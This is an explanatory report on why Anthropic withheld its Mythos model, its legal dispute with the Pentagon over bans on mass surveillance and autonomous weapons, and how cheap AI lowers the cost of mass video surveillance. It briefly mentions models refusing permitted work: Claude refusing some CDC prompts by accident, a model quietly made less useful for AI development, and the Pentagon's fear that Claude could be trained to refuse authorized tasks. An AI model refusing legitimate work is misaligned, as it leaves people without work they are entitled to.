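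Anthropic also lifted different safeguards for different users. LLM Reference reported that all Mythos 5 participants could use the model's full hacking abilities, but only approved biology researchers could use its full biology abilities. This fits a concern about misuse better than a shortage of chips.

Neither danger nor lack of capacity explains some of the blocked uses well. Fable also refuses certain requests that could help a competitor copy it through distillation. At launch, Anthropic secretly made the model less useful for developing advanced language models, a change it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it began openly sending those requests to Opus 4.8, Stratechery reported. Anthropic said it feared speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but any company would prefer not to help its rivals.

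These later decisions show that Anthropic takes the hacking risk seriously enough to limit what it sells. They are weaker evidence of why it withheld the whole model in April, and not just its dangerous abilities. The most plausible explanation is that it had both reasons. A shortage of computing capacity would probably have delayed or limited a public launch anyway, while concern about hacking determined who got the model first and what the public version would refuse to do.

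### Why not charge more?

A lab that is short of chips can raise its prices instead of withholding a model. OpenAI did something like this in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens while Altman said publicly that the company had run out of GPUs. Anthropic already had a price for Mythos Preview and could have offered it to everyone.

Anthropic would not necessarily have lost money by moving chips from Opus to Mythos, either. If Mythos needed five times the computing and sold for five times the price, each megawatt would have earned the same as before. At $50 and $250 per million tokens, each megawatt would have earned twice as much. A company interested only in revenue should have been willing to sell at least some access to Mythos to anyone who would pay.

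A higher price per token wouldn't have discouraged subscribers, who pay a flat fee. Stratechery cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 plan could yield $8,000 worth of Claude tokens. Many subscribers would also have been angry if their plans had left out the best model. Anthropic couldn't be sure how many customers would pay the higher price, and if it had underestimated demand, businesses that depended on Claude would have had more outages. But it could have handled both problems by excluding subscribers and setting strict rate limits for everyone else.

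A high price would have done much less to reduce the danger than to ease the shortage. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can easily afford $125 for a million tokens if the result is a way into a bank, and it might well outbid the volunteers who maintain the software under attack. A lab worried about hacking has to vet its customers, as Anthropic did. Its choice of vetting over a higher price is one of the better reasons to think the shortage was not its only motive.

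A lab might also avoid selling a model publicly, whatever the price, because competitors could buy access and use it for distillation. It could have this reason even if it had enough capacity and no fear of hacking.

### The skeptics' case

The skeptics' case is strongest when it combines the shortage and the publicity, which they often treat as separate complaints. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos to the public in April, it lost very little by withholding it, and calling the model too dangerous made an embarrassing shortage look like evidence that the model was powerful and the company restrained.

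The publicity was valuable. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within weeks, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called Wall Street's chief executives to an emergency meeting about Mythos. Many of the companies in the program were also the kind of large customer Anthropic most wanted. The free credits let them try its best model, and at Anthropic's usual serving cost, $100 million of use would have required only about $15 million of computing.

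Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) suggested at the time that refusing to release the model could benefit the company in the long run. Anthropic filed confidentially for the offering on June 1, expanded the Mythos program the next day and released Fable a week later.

Some critics doubted the claims themselves. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accused Anthropic of publishing a marketing post in "purposely vague language that obscures evidence", as quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk*. The hashes and the fixed flaws partly address this complaint, but outsiders couldn't check most of the thousands of vulnerabilities Anthropic said it had found.

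The timing of Fable's release also looks odd if Anthropic was holding Mythos back to give defenders time. Amodei said in early May that Mythos had found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities and that "only a small fraction have been fixed". Five weeks later, Anthropic began selling Fable, a model of the same class, to the public. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.5, which did almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of a complete cyberattack. By then, keeping Mythos from the public may have cost Anthropic sales without doing much to stop attackers, who could turn to a competitor.

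Anthropic's supporters can reply that a few weeks still matter. Mythos found almost 300 flaws in Firefox alone, compared with about 20 for an earlier model, and the browser's developers could start fixing them before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that releasing the model to cybersecurity defenders first could be a template for other models with strong hacking abilities, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. The later Cyber Verification Program broadly follows that template.

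Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially. He had a strong incentive to say so, and if the company was short of chips, the loss may have been small. But the warnings also hurt the company in ways that a marketing department would not have chosen. Officials who believed that Mythos was dangerous tried to limit Anthropic's customers in April, and in June they shut down its two newest models while it was preparing to sell shares.

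Publicity also poorly explains the limits that remain. In November, a new Mythos release no longer caused emergency meetings, yet Anthropic still made security teams apply for abilities that it could have sold to anyone at $40 per million tokens. The April decision is harder to judge because Anthropic's internal forecasts from that March, which would show whether it expected to have enough chips for a public launch, are not public.

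## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage restrictions

In February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. The government had threatened penalties that could cost Anthropic far more than the contract. Losing the contract alone might have mattered little, because it was small for such a fast-growing company and Anthropic was short of chips.

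### Two restrictions on military use

In 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's two-year agreement dated from July, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

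Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 these allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Anthropic still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without a human decision. The surveillance ban did not protect people in other countries.

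Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep its promises. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. Software in Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

### The demand for all lawful uses

In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that a similar term be included in every department contract to buy AI services.

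Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not be enough to prevent such surveillance.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency. He also said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26 Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

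The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3. It was legally narrower than his announcement, barring Anthropic from supplying national security systems but not stopping contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

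### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She reasoned that officials who feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating after the designation or discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

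The case in Washington, D.C., concerned a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. On April 8, the federal appeals court there refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The decision shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it keep working with other agencies, according to MeriTalk. After Lin's August ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

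On September 25 the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws.

Neither case seems to be over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s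 Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because the full court has reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, while civilian agencies can still buy it.

### Why refusing looks cheap

The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million over two years under the agreement, or $100 million a year if spread evenly. That was about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was about $14 billion in February 2026. It is unclear how much the Pentagon actually spent.

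Anthropic's estimate of its defense business was a little higher. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, told the court that the company expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. That figure included both existing and expected contracts.

At Anthropic's average margin for the first half of 2026, $100 million a year in revenue from the Pentagon would have left about $85 million after the cost of running the models. But other customers were waiting for the same computing capacity, so losing the Pentagon's business would have cost Anthropic almost nothing.

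That makes the refusal look cheap, but a chip shortage doesn't explain it well. At $50 million of revenue per megawatt, $100 million of work would occupy about 2 of the roughly 2,000 megawatts Anthropic had at the start of the year. Dropping the contract would have freed about 0.1% of its capacity, and less if some of the work ran on classified hardware that ordinary customers couldn't use.

Lin found that the bans had been in place for two years, so keeping them would have left the Pentagon's existing work unchanged and freed no chips. Dropping them might have brought in a lot of new surveillance work, but a lab worried about volume could have limited tokens or raised its price. It would have had no reason to object to autonomous weapons in particular.

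Anthropic also negotiated as if it wanted the business. It gave up most of its restrictions and exchanged drafts with the Pentagon for three months. Constantin (2026) concluded in *Anthropic*, based on the emails, that the dispute was over safeguards, not access. Even after Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic said it had "every intention" of continuing to support the military. A lab that simply wanted to leave could have let the agreement end and avoided a public fight, though Amodei did repeatedly offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a lab that didn't care about the contract might also have done.

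### What Anthropic risked by refusing

The contract was only a small part of what Anthropic could lose. The losses below overlap, so they should not be added together.

| What was at risk | Possible size | Had Hegseth threatened it before the refusal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 2025 agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | Yes |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | Yes |
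| All public-sector business | More than $500 million a year, expected in 2026 | Yes, he had threatened a ban at other agencies |
| Contractors and other worried customers | "Multiple billions" of 2026 revenue | Yes for companies tied to the Pentagon, no for the rest |
| Computing from suppliers that also work for the military | Much of Anthropic's capacity | Yes, if he meant the threat literally |

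Until February 24, Anthropic seemed to risk little more than the contract by refusing. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had become public. Anthropic's refusals in December and January are therefore weaker evidence of its values than its refusal on February 26, after Amodei had heard the threat in person.

The estimate of multiple billions came from Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, who was trying to persuade a court that the company needed urgent protection. Amodei had sounded much calmer a few days earlier, on March 5, when Anthropic told customers that the designation "plainly applies only" to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Both statements may have been sincere, since Amodei was describing what the law allowed and Rao was estimating what would happen if nervous customers assumed the worst.

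The dispute did make some customers wary. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told the court that a partner had switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which ended more than $100 million in expected sales. The dispute also disrupted talks with financial companies over about $180 million in business. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. Together, these cases involved about $300 million in business, most of it not yet under contract. That is more than the value of the whole Pentagon agreement.

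By a rough calculation, the threat outweighed the contract if Anthropic thought it had more than a 10% chance of losing $2 billion in other revenue. At an 85% margin, that loss would cost $1.7 billion, while the Pentagon agreement could have brought in at most $170 million over two years.

The chip shortage would have made that lost business easier to replace, because other customers were waiting for capacity. At $50 million per megawatt, $2 billion of business uses about 40 megawatts. A lab with idle chips would have found the same loss much harder to replace. But the shortage would not have protected Anthropic from a loss of trust. Rao warned that the dispute could also make it more expensive to raise the money Anthropic needed to buy more chips.

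The shortage also made Hegseth's threat more dangerous in one respect, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing and also work for the Pentagon. If they had followed his ban on "any commercial activity", Anthropic could have lost many of the chips it needed to serve anyone. Lin later found that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a boycott. Anthropic's lawyers could probably have predicted that, but not how quickly a court would act or whether its suppliers would wait for the ruling.

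Accepting the Pentagon's terms might not have protected Anthropic. Government lawyers later argued that the company could secretly alter Claude's behavior whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties just by agreeing on February 27. If so, refusing did the company less harm than it seemed to. But Hegseth had told Amodei that agreeing would avoid the penalties, and Anthropic's decision should be judged by what Amodei knew at the time.

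Refusing also brought Anthropic useful publicity. LightSource reported that on February 28 Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US rankings. But serving new free users takes chips, which were in short supply. Anthropic may also have feared losing staff if it gave in. It told the court that dropping the bans would "contradict our deeply held values", and many employees had presumably joined because of those values.

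The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic would risk a lot of money to keep the two bans. It is weaker evidence of the company's motive, because the argument that Claude was not reliable enough is consistent with both concern for the victims and fear of being blamed.

### The companies that accepted

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI technology on its classified networks. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. If the department followed Hegseth's January order, all eight accepted some version of "any lawful use".

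OpenAI says that its Pentagon work excludes mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, which sounds much like Anthropic's position. A contract could exclude those two uses and still allow all lawful uses, by stating that current law already forbids the two. Anthropic wanted bans that would hold even if the uses were lawful. The difference would matter if the law changed, or if government lawyers read it more loosely than the company did. Amodei reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but he had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge.

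The eight companies differ a great deal in what the work costs them and what else they sell.

| Company | Cost position | Commercial reason to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Own large data centres and already share a military cloud contract | Protects cloud sales worth far more than the AI work |
| Nvidia | Earns most of its money from chips, whoever runs the models | More use of AI increases demand for chips |
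| OpenAI | Short of chips in spring 2026 | Gains a customer that a competitor has lost |
| SpaceX | Built data centres before it had tenants for them | Has capacity to fill and other government business to protect |
| Reflection | Young lab with few established customers | Gains revenue and credibility |

Accepting was the obvious commercial choice for the four cloud companies. They had already paid much of the fixed cost of serving the military, and refusing could have endangered their other contracts. They would probably have signed even if their executives had doubts about the uses, so their acceptance is weak evidence about their values. Nvidia's acceptance is also weak evidence, since the company does not bear most of the cost of answering users' questions.

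OpenAI is the most useful comparison because, like Anthropic, it sold access to its own models and was short of chips. Less than four weeks after its Pentagon agreement, it announced Sora's closure, partly because of the shortage. OpenAI still accepted the Pentagon's business, which makes it less likely that Anthropic refused because it was short of chips.

But OpenAI may not have faced the same choice as Anthropic. If the Pentagon offered OpenAI wording that it had refused Anthropic, the two companies might have behaved differently even with identical values. Companies that signed in May had also seen what happened to Anthropic, and some may have wanted to avoid the same treatment.

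A company's decision doesn't always reflect what its staff believe. OpenAI and Google kept working with the Pentagon. However, some of their employees filed a brief in a personal capacity to support Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

None of these nine companies' decisions clearly shows whether cost or conviction drove it, because Anthropic refused while other customers were waiting for its chips, and each of the others had a commercial reason to accept.

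### Who should decide on lawful uses

The Pentagon's case does not depend on whether Anthropic was sincere. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts can stop the government from breaking them, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could add its own limits, the military's powers would depend partly on which company had won a contract, and a chief executive with worse judgment than Amodei's could block something the country badly needed.

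The argument also has a practical side, since a commander needs to know in advance that a system will work. Michael testified that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Still, a military would understandably not want to have to call a supplier during an attack.

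The appeals court also had some reason to worry about Claude's design. Anthropic can't change a model after delivering it, but it trains the next one, and training affects which requests a model refuses. In 2025, for example, the ordinary version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, apparently by accident, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A company with strong views about surveillance could deliberately train a model to refuse surveillance work, though the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and might notice.

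Anthropic's best reply is that the law may permit things that voters never knowingly approved, because legislators did not foresee what AI could do. Refusing to sell something also takes no power away from the government, which can buy it elsewhere or ask Congress to require the sale. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". If so, the two bans could not have given Anthropic a veto over the military.

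In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", even though he writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He objects instead to a supplier that stays in military systems while keeping control over their lawful use. That is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon replace Anthropic, but a much weaker one for punishing companies that buy Claude for work unrelated to defense.

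A supplier that the military can't replace quickly is the hardest case. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude, and during that time the Pentagon still depended on a company it had called a security risk. A government that wants to be free of its suppliers' restrictions would do better to keep several models ready, even if it has to pay for computing it rarely needs.

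## High cost as an unplanned limit on mass surveillance

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance matters only if a government could otherwise afford such surveillance. Until recently, watching a whole population took more people than almost any government could pay, and that expense protected privacy even where the law did not. An unplanned cost limit like this one exists only because a harmful use is expensive, not because anyone chose to impose it. The price of running AI models may be another such limit, since a model monitoring every camera in a country has to process an enormous number of tokens.

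### Practical protections of privacy

Judges and legal scholars discussed such limits well before current AI models. In *United States v. Jones*, investigators attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but disagreed about why. Five relied on the physical act of attaching the tracker. Justice Samuel Alito (2012), joined by three others, thought the length of the tracking mattered more.

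Before computers, Alito wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft. The police would have done that only in an unusually important investigation, so the practical protection was always weakest for the people the government most wanted to watch. Alito would have preferred legislation on cheap trackers, but Congress and most states had passed none. He left open whether long tracking would be a search in a case so serious that the police might have paid for a team of agents anyway.

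*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) describes these protections in general terms as latent structural constraints, which exist when the current state of technology makes some conduct too laborious or expensive to do on a large scale. Paper court files were a latent constraint, whereas a fence is an explicit one because someone built it to keep people out. Anyone could look for a stranger's bank details at a records office, but they had to ask a clerk for boxes of documents and read thousands of pages. That protection disappeared when searchable court records went online, although no legislator had voted to remove it.

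While high cost lasts, it can limit mass surveillance better than a law. Drivers can break a speed limit and risk the fine, but they can't go faster than their car allows. But lawmakers may not notice they are relying on cost, since they never had to write a rule. A cost that stops a police agency from reading everyone's messages will also stop a national library from summarizing its old letters.

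Bankston and Soltani (2014) quantified Alito's argument in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* by estimating what it would cost federal agents to follow one suspect around the clock for 28 days.

| Method | Cost per hour | Total for 28 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
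| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the old one. This fits the Court's decisions fairly well. The justices allowed beepers on public roads in 1983, and a beeper is less than three times cheaper than following someone with five cars. A GPS tracker is almost 300 times cheaper than a beeper.

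Bankston and Soltani admitted that a factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary. They also expected critics to say that the rule punishes the police for being efficient, and replied that the law should respond only to radical increases in police power. The rule works less well for gradual change. If a technique became five times cheaper and then five times cheaper again, neither step would break the rule, though together they would cut the cost by a factor of 25. Bankston and Soltani would compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, but it isn't obvious where one generation of AI models ends and the next begins.

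The Supreme Court has since replaced part of the protection that high cost once gave with law. In 2018 it held that the police conduct a search when they get days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. On June 29, 2026, it extended that rule to a few hours of location data held by a company that makes smartphone software, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The vote was 6–3, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and Alito was among the dissenters.

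Both rulings concern data that the government forces a company to hand over. Federal agencies also buy location records, browsing histories and other personal data from commercial brokers, and they maintain that they don't need a warrant to do so, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that the police conduct a search when they use AI to analyze video from cameras in public places in their "real-time crime centers", but concedes that the courts have yet to settle the question.

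### From collecting data to understanding it

Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of reviewing the information police collected. That cost is small for one suspect, but for a whole country it would once have been larger than all the other costs.

According to Just Security, a US Army program during the Vietnam War used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights organizations, antiwar demonstrations and women's groups. It kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 for each agent. At that rate, keeping files on all 200 million Americans at the time would have required three million agents. High cost therefore protected most of the population, but not the groups the Army had chosen to watch.

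In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, Schneier (2023) distinguishes surveillance (recording where people go and whom they talk to) from spying (finding out what they say). Phones and credit cards had already made surveillance cheap. Spying stayed expensive because someone had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Schneier expected AI to remove that obstacle, since a model can summarize an hour of talk or sort millions of conversations by topic.

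Others have made the same argument since the Pentagon dispute. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, gives the example of a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. An agency with one such linguist would reserve that person for its most important targets. A model can process every dialect at once, so CEPA concludes that computing and storage become the limit instead. Nazzaro's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* quotes Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, who thinks the obstacle used to be collecting data and is now analyzing it.

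Older software had already done some of the analysts' work. Just Security describes tools from the company Palantir that link government and commercial records through a shared name or phone number. But analysts had to sort the information into categories first. Language models can process reports, transcripts and posts without that sorting, and can guess a writer's politics from text that never mentions politics.

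CEPA overstates its case when it adds that the cost of extra surveillance approaches zero. If computing is the new limit, monitoring each additional camera or conversation still uses some of it.

### When high cost is the real obstacle

High cost limits mass surveillance only if nothing else would have prevented it. Owen Daniels of CSET told Nazzaro it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wants to use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. The Pentagon's Emil Michael called the idea "crazy". If they are right, cheaper models would make little difference to the Pentagon, though other agencies or later officials might want to use them for mass surveillance.

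High cost limits surveillance only if the buyer also has no cheap substitute. According to Just Security, Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. An agency that only wants to know who attends a certain mosque can use data like this instead of paying for an AI model to study video of the entrance. The price of tokens matters much more to an agency that wants to know what people there said.

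Finally, cost limits surveillance only if money spent on it leaves less for something else the buyer wants. A police force faces that tradeoff in an ordinary year, but a government that fears a revolution may not, and such a government is also more likely to misuse what it learns.

### The price of watching every camera

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh estimated what it would cost to have a model process footage from every security camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame, and a price of 10 cents per million input tokens, which he said was enough for a fairly good open-source model.

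A camera that captures one frame every ten seconds produces 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year. A hundred million cameras would produce 3.15 × 10¹⁴ frames a year and, at 1,000 tokens each, 3.15 × 10¹⁷ tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, processing them would cost $31.5 billion a year, or $315 per camera.

Using people instead would require five million on duty at every moment of the year, if each could watch 20 cameras at once. Paying them $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, would cost $2.2 trillion. The cheap model costs about a seventieth of that, a difference well past the factor of ten that Bankston and Soltani proposed.

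An expensive model removes most of this advantage. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million input tokens, which would bring the bill to about $1.6 trillion, or nearly $15,800 per camera. That is only slightly less than the cost of the agents. Guards paid $20 an hour would do the work for about $880 billion, so a government might save money by hiring them instead of running Opus on every frame.

Other models' prices fall between these two. OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, costs twice as much for input as Dwarkesh assumed. If it also wrote a 20-token note about each frame, which his estimate leaves out, the total would be about $71 billion. The Chinese company ByteDance charges 6 yuan per million input tokens for Doubao 2.1 Pro, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). ByteDance presents the model as a match for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. At about seven yuan to the dollar,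 input alone would cost $270 billion, so surveillance with a model near the Opus level could cost far less than $1.6 trillion.

A sensible agency would not send every frame to a model, however. Most frames show an empty corridor or a parked car, and simple motion-detection software can discard them. If 5% of frames remain, running the cheap model on them costs $1.58 billion. That model then passes the most interesting ones, 0.01% of all frames, to the $5 model, which adds $158 million. The total is about $1.7 billion, or $17 per camera.

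Those percentages are guesses, and a camera on a busy street will record movement in far more than 5% of its frames. But if the cheap model processed half of all frames and the expensive one processed 0.1%, it would still cost only $17 billion. Unless the agency needs to examine nearly everything, what it chooses to examine affects the cost as much as which model it uses.

At one frame every ten seconds, a camera could also miss passing cars, because a car at 30 miles an hour travels more than 130 metres between frames. One frame a second would catch most cars but would cost ten times as much.

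| Version of the program | Model cost per year | Compared with US intelligence spending of about $106 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dwarkesh's estimate | $31.5 billion | 30% |
| Same, with 70 million cameras | $22 billion | 21% |
| Same, with one frame a second | $315 billion | 3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with a short note on each frame | $71 billion | 67% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro, input only | About $270 billion | 2.5 times |
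| A $5 model on every frame | $1.6 trillion | 15 times |
| Filtered frames, with two models | $1.7 billion | 1.6% |

### Cameras, storage and staff

Dwarkesh gave no source for the 100 million cameras. The OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief in support of Anthropic estimated that there were about 70 million in 2018, so 100 million is plausible by now. But either figure is a poor guide to how many cameras a government could use, because many belong to shops, landlords and homeowners, and some record only to a local device. If an agency could get live video from a million cameras, processing it with the cheap model would cost $315 million a year. The agency would still lack access to the other 99 million, however cheap tokens became.

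Connecting every camera could easily cost more than running the filtered program's models. At $5 a month per connection, it would cost $6 billion a year, even if every owner agreed. Storage would be cheaper. If a frame takes up 100 kilobytes and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping every frame for 30 days would cost about $620 million a year. An agency that kept only the model's short notes could store a year of them for about $6 million.

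The number of staff needed depends on how often the system raises false alarms. A hundred million cameras produce 864 billion frames a day, so one false alarm per million frames would mean 864,000 a day. At two minutes per alarm and $50 an hour, having officers dismiss them would cost about $530 million a year. At one false alarm per 10,000 frames, it would cost $53 billion, more than the cheap model itself, and the old shortage of analysts would return.

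An agency can save money by not checking a model's answers, so the expense of checking restrains careful governments more than careless ones. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by between 20% and 60%, and warns that analysts may trust them anyway. An analyst may also expect more blame for ignoring a real threat than for acting on a false one. The resulting mistakes harm people such as a traveller whom border officers keep stopping or someone who can't get off a watchlist, and that harm never appears in the agency's budget.

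### Would there be enough chips?

A government with $31.5 billion to spend might still be unable to buy enough tokens for the unfiltered program, which would use about 26 quadrillion a month. That is about eight times what Google's models were processing across all its products in May 2026, which was over 3.2 quadrillion a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

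The cameras would produce 864 trillion tokens a day, which is also more than the total for all of China, put at just over 500 trillion by TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). ByteDance's Doubao models were handling 180 trillion a day in June, Securities Times reported. The cameras would need 600 billion tokens a minute, while the service through which other companies' software uses Google's models reached nearly 32 billion a minute in October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google had little spare capacity for such a customer, since it described itself as "supply constrained" in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

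Token counts are a rough measure, though. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that an earlier Google total mostly reflected computing effort rather than how much people used the products. The totals also combine tokens from small and large models, and tokens read with tokens written, although one token can take many times more computing than another.

Electrical power gives a better comparison. At the worked contract's rate of $12 million per megawatt a year, $31.5 billion would pay for about 2,600 megawatts for a year if the seller made no profit. At Anthropic's estimated revenue of $50 million per megawatt, it would pay for 630. Companies that host open-source models compete mainly on price, so the true figure is probably closer to 2,600 megawatts, which is more than Anthropic's whole capacity at the start of 2026. A government could build or rent this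 much over a few years, but buying it all at once would push the price well above 10 cents.

The $5 version would take about 31,500 megawatts at $50 million per megawatt, six times what Anthropic was expected to have by the end of 2026. No lab could sell that service today at any price, even if it were willing to. The filtered version would need about 135 megawatts, less than half the capacity of the Memphis site that Anthropic rented from SpaceX.

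### What governments can afford

The United States spent about $106 billion on civilian and military intelligence in fiscal year 2024. State and local governments spent roughly $135 billion on police in 2021, and the FBI's budget is about $11 billion a year. The FBI could not pay for Dwarkesh's program even with its entire budget. The intelligence agencies together could, but they would have to cut almost a third of their current work.

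The $31.5 billion comes to about $200 for each of about 155 million taxpayers, who might not find that shocking. The National Interest's *The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance* quoted an estimate, now more than a decade old, that the National Security Agency's surveillance cost $574 per taxpayer a year. Congress could approve $31.5 billion, so for the national government the limit is as much political as financial.

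A high cost also makes a surveillance program hard to hide. Congress would have to vote for an extra $31.5 billion, and someone would ask what it was for. A $1.7 billion program could fit inside a classified budget without most members of Congress hearing of it.

Smaller buyers have smaller bills, because the cost depends on the number of cameras.

| Buyer | Cheap model on every frame | $5 model on every frame | Filtered frames |
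| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National government, 100 million cameras | $31.5 billion | $1.6 trillion | $1.7 billion |
| City police, 10,000 cameras | $3.2 million | $158 million | $174,000 |
| Town police, 200 cameras | $63,000 | $3.2 million | $3,500 |

A town could run a cheap model on every frame for less than the cost of one more officer. If thousands of police forces did this and shared the results, the country could end up with much of Dwarkesh's program even though no single government had decided to pay for it.

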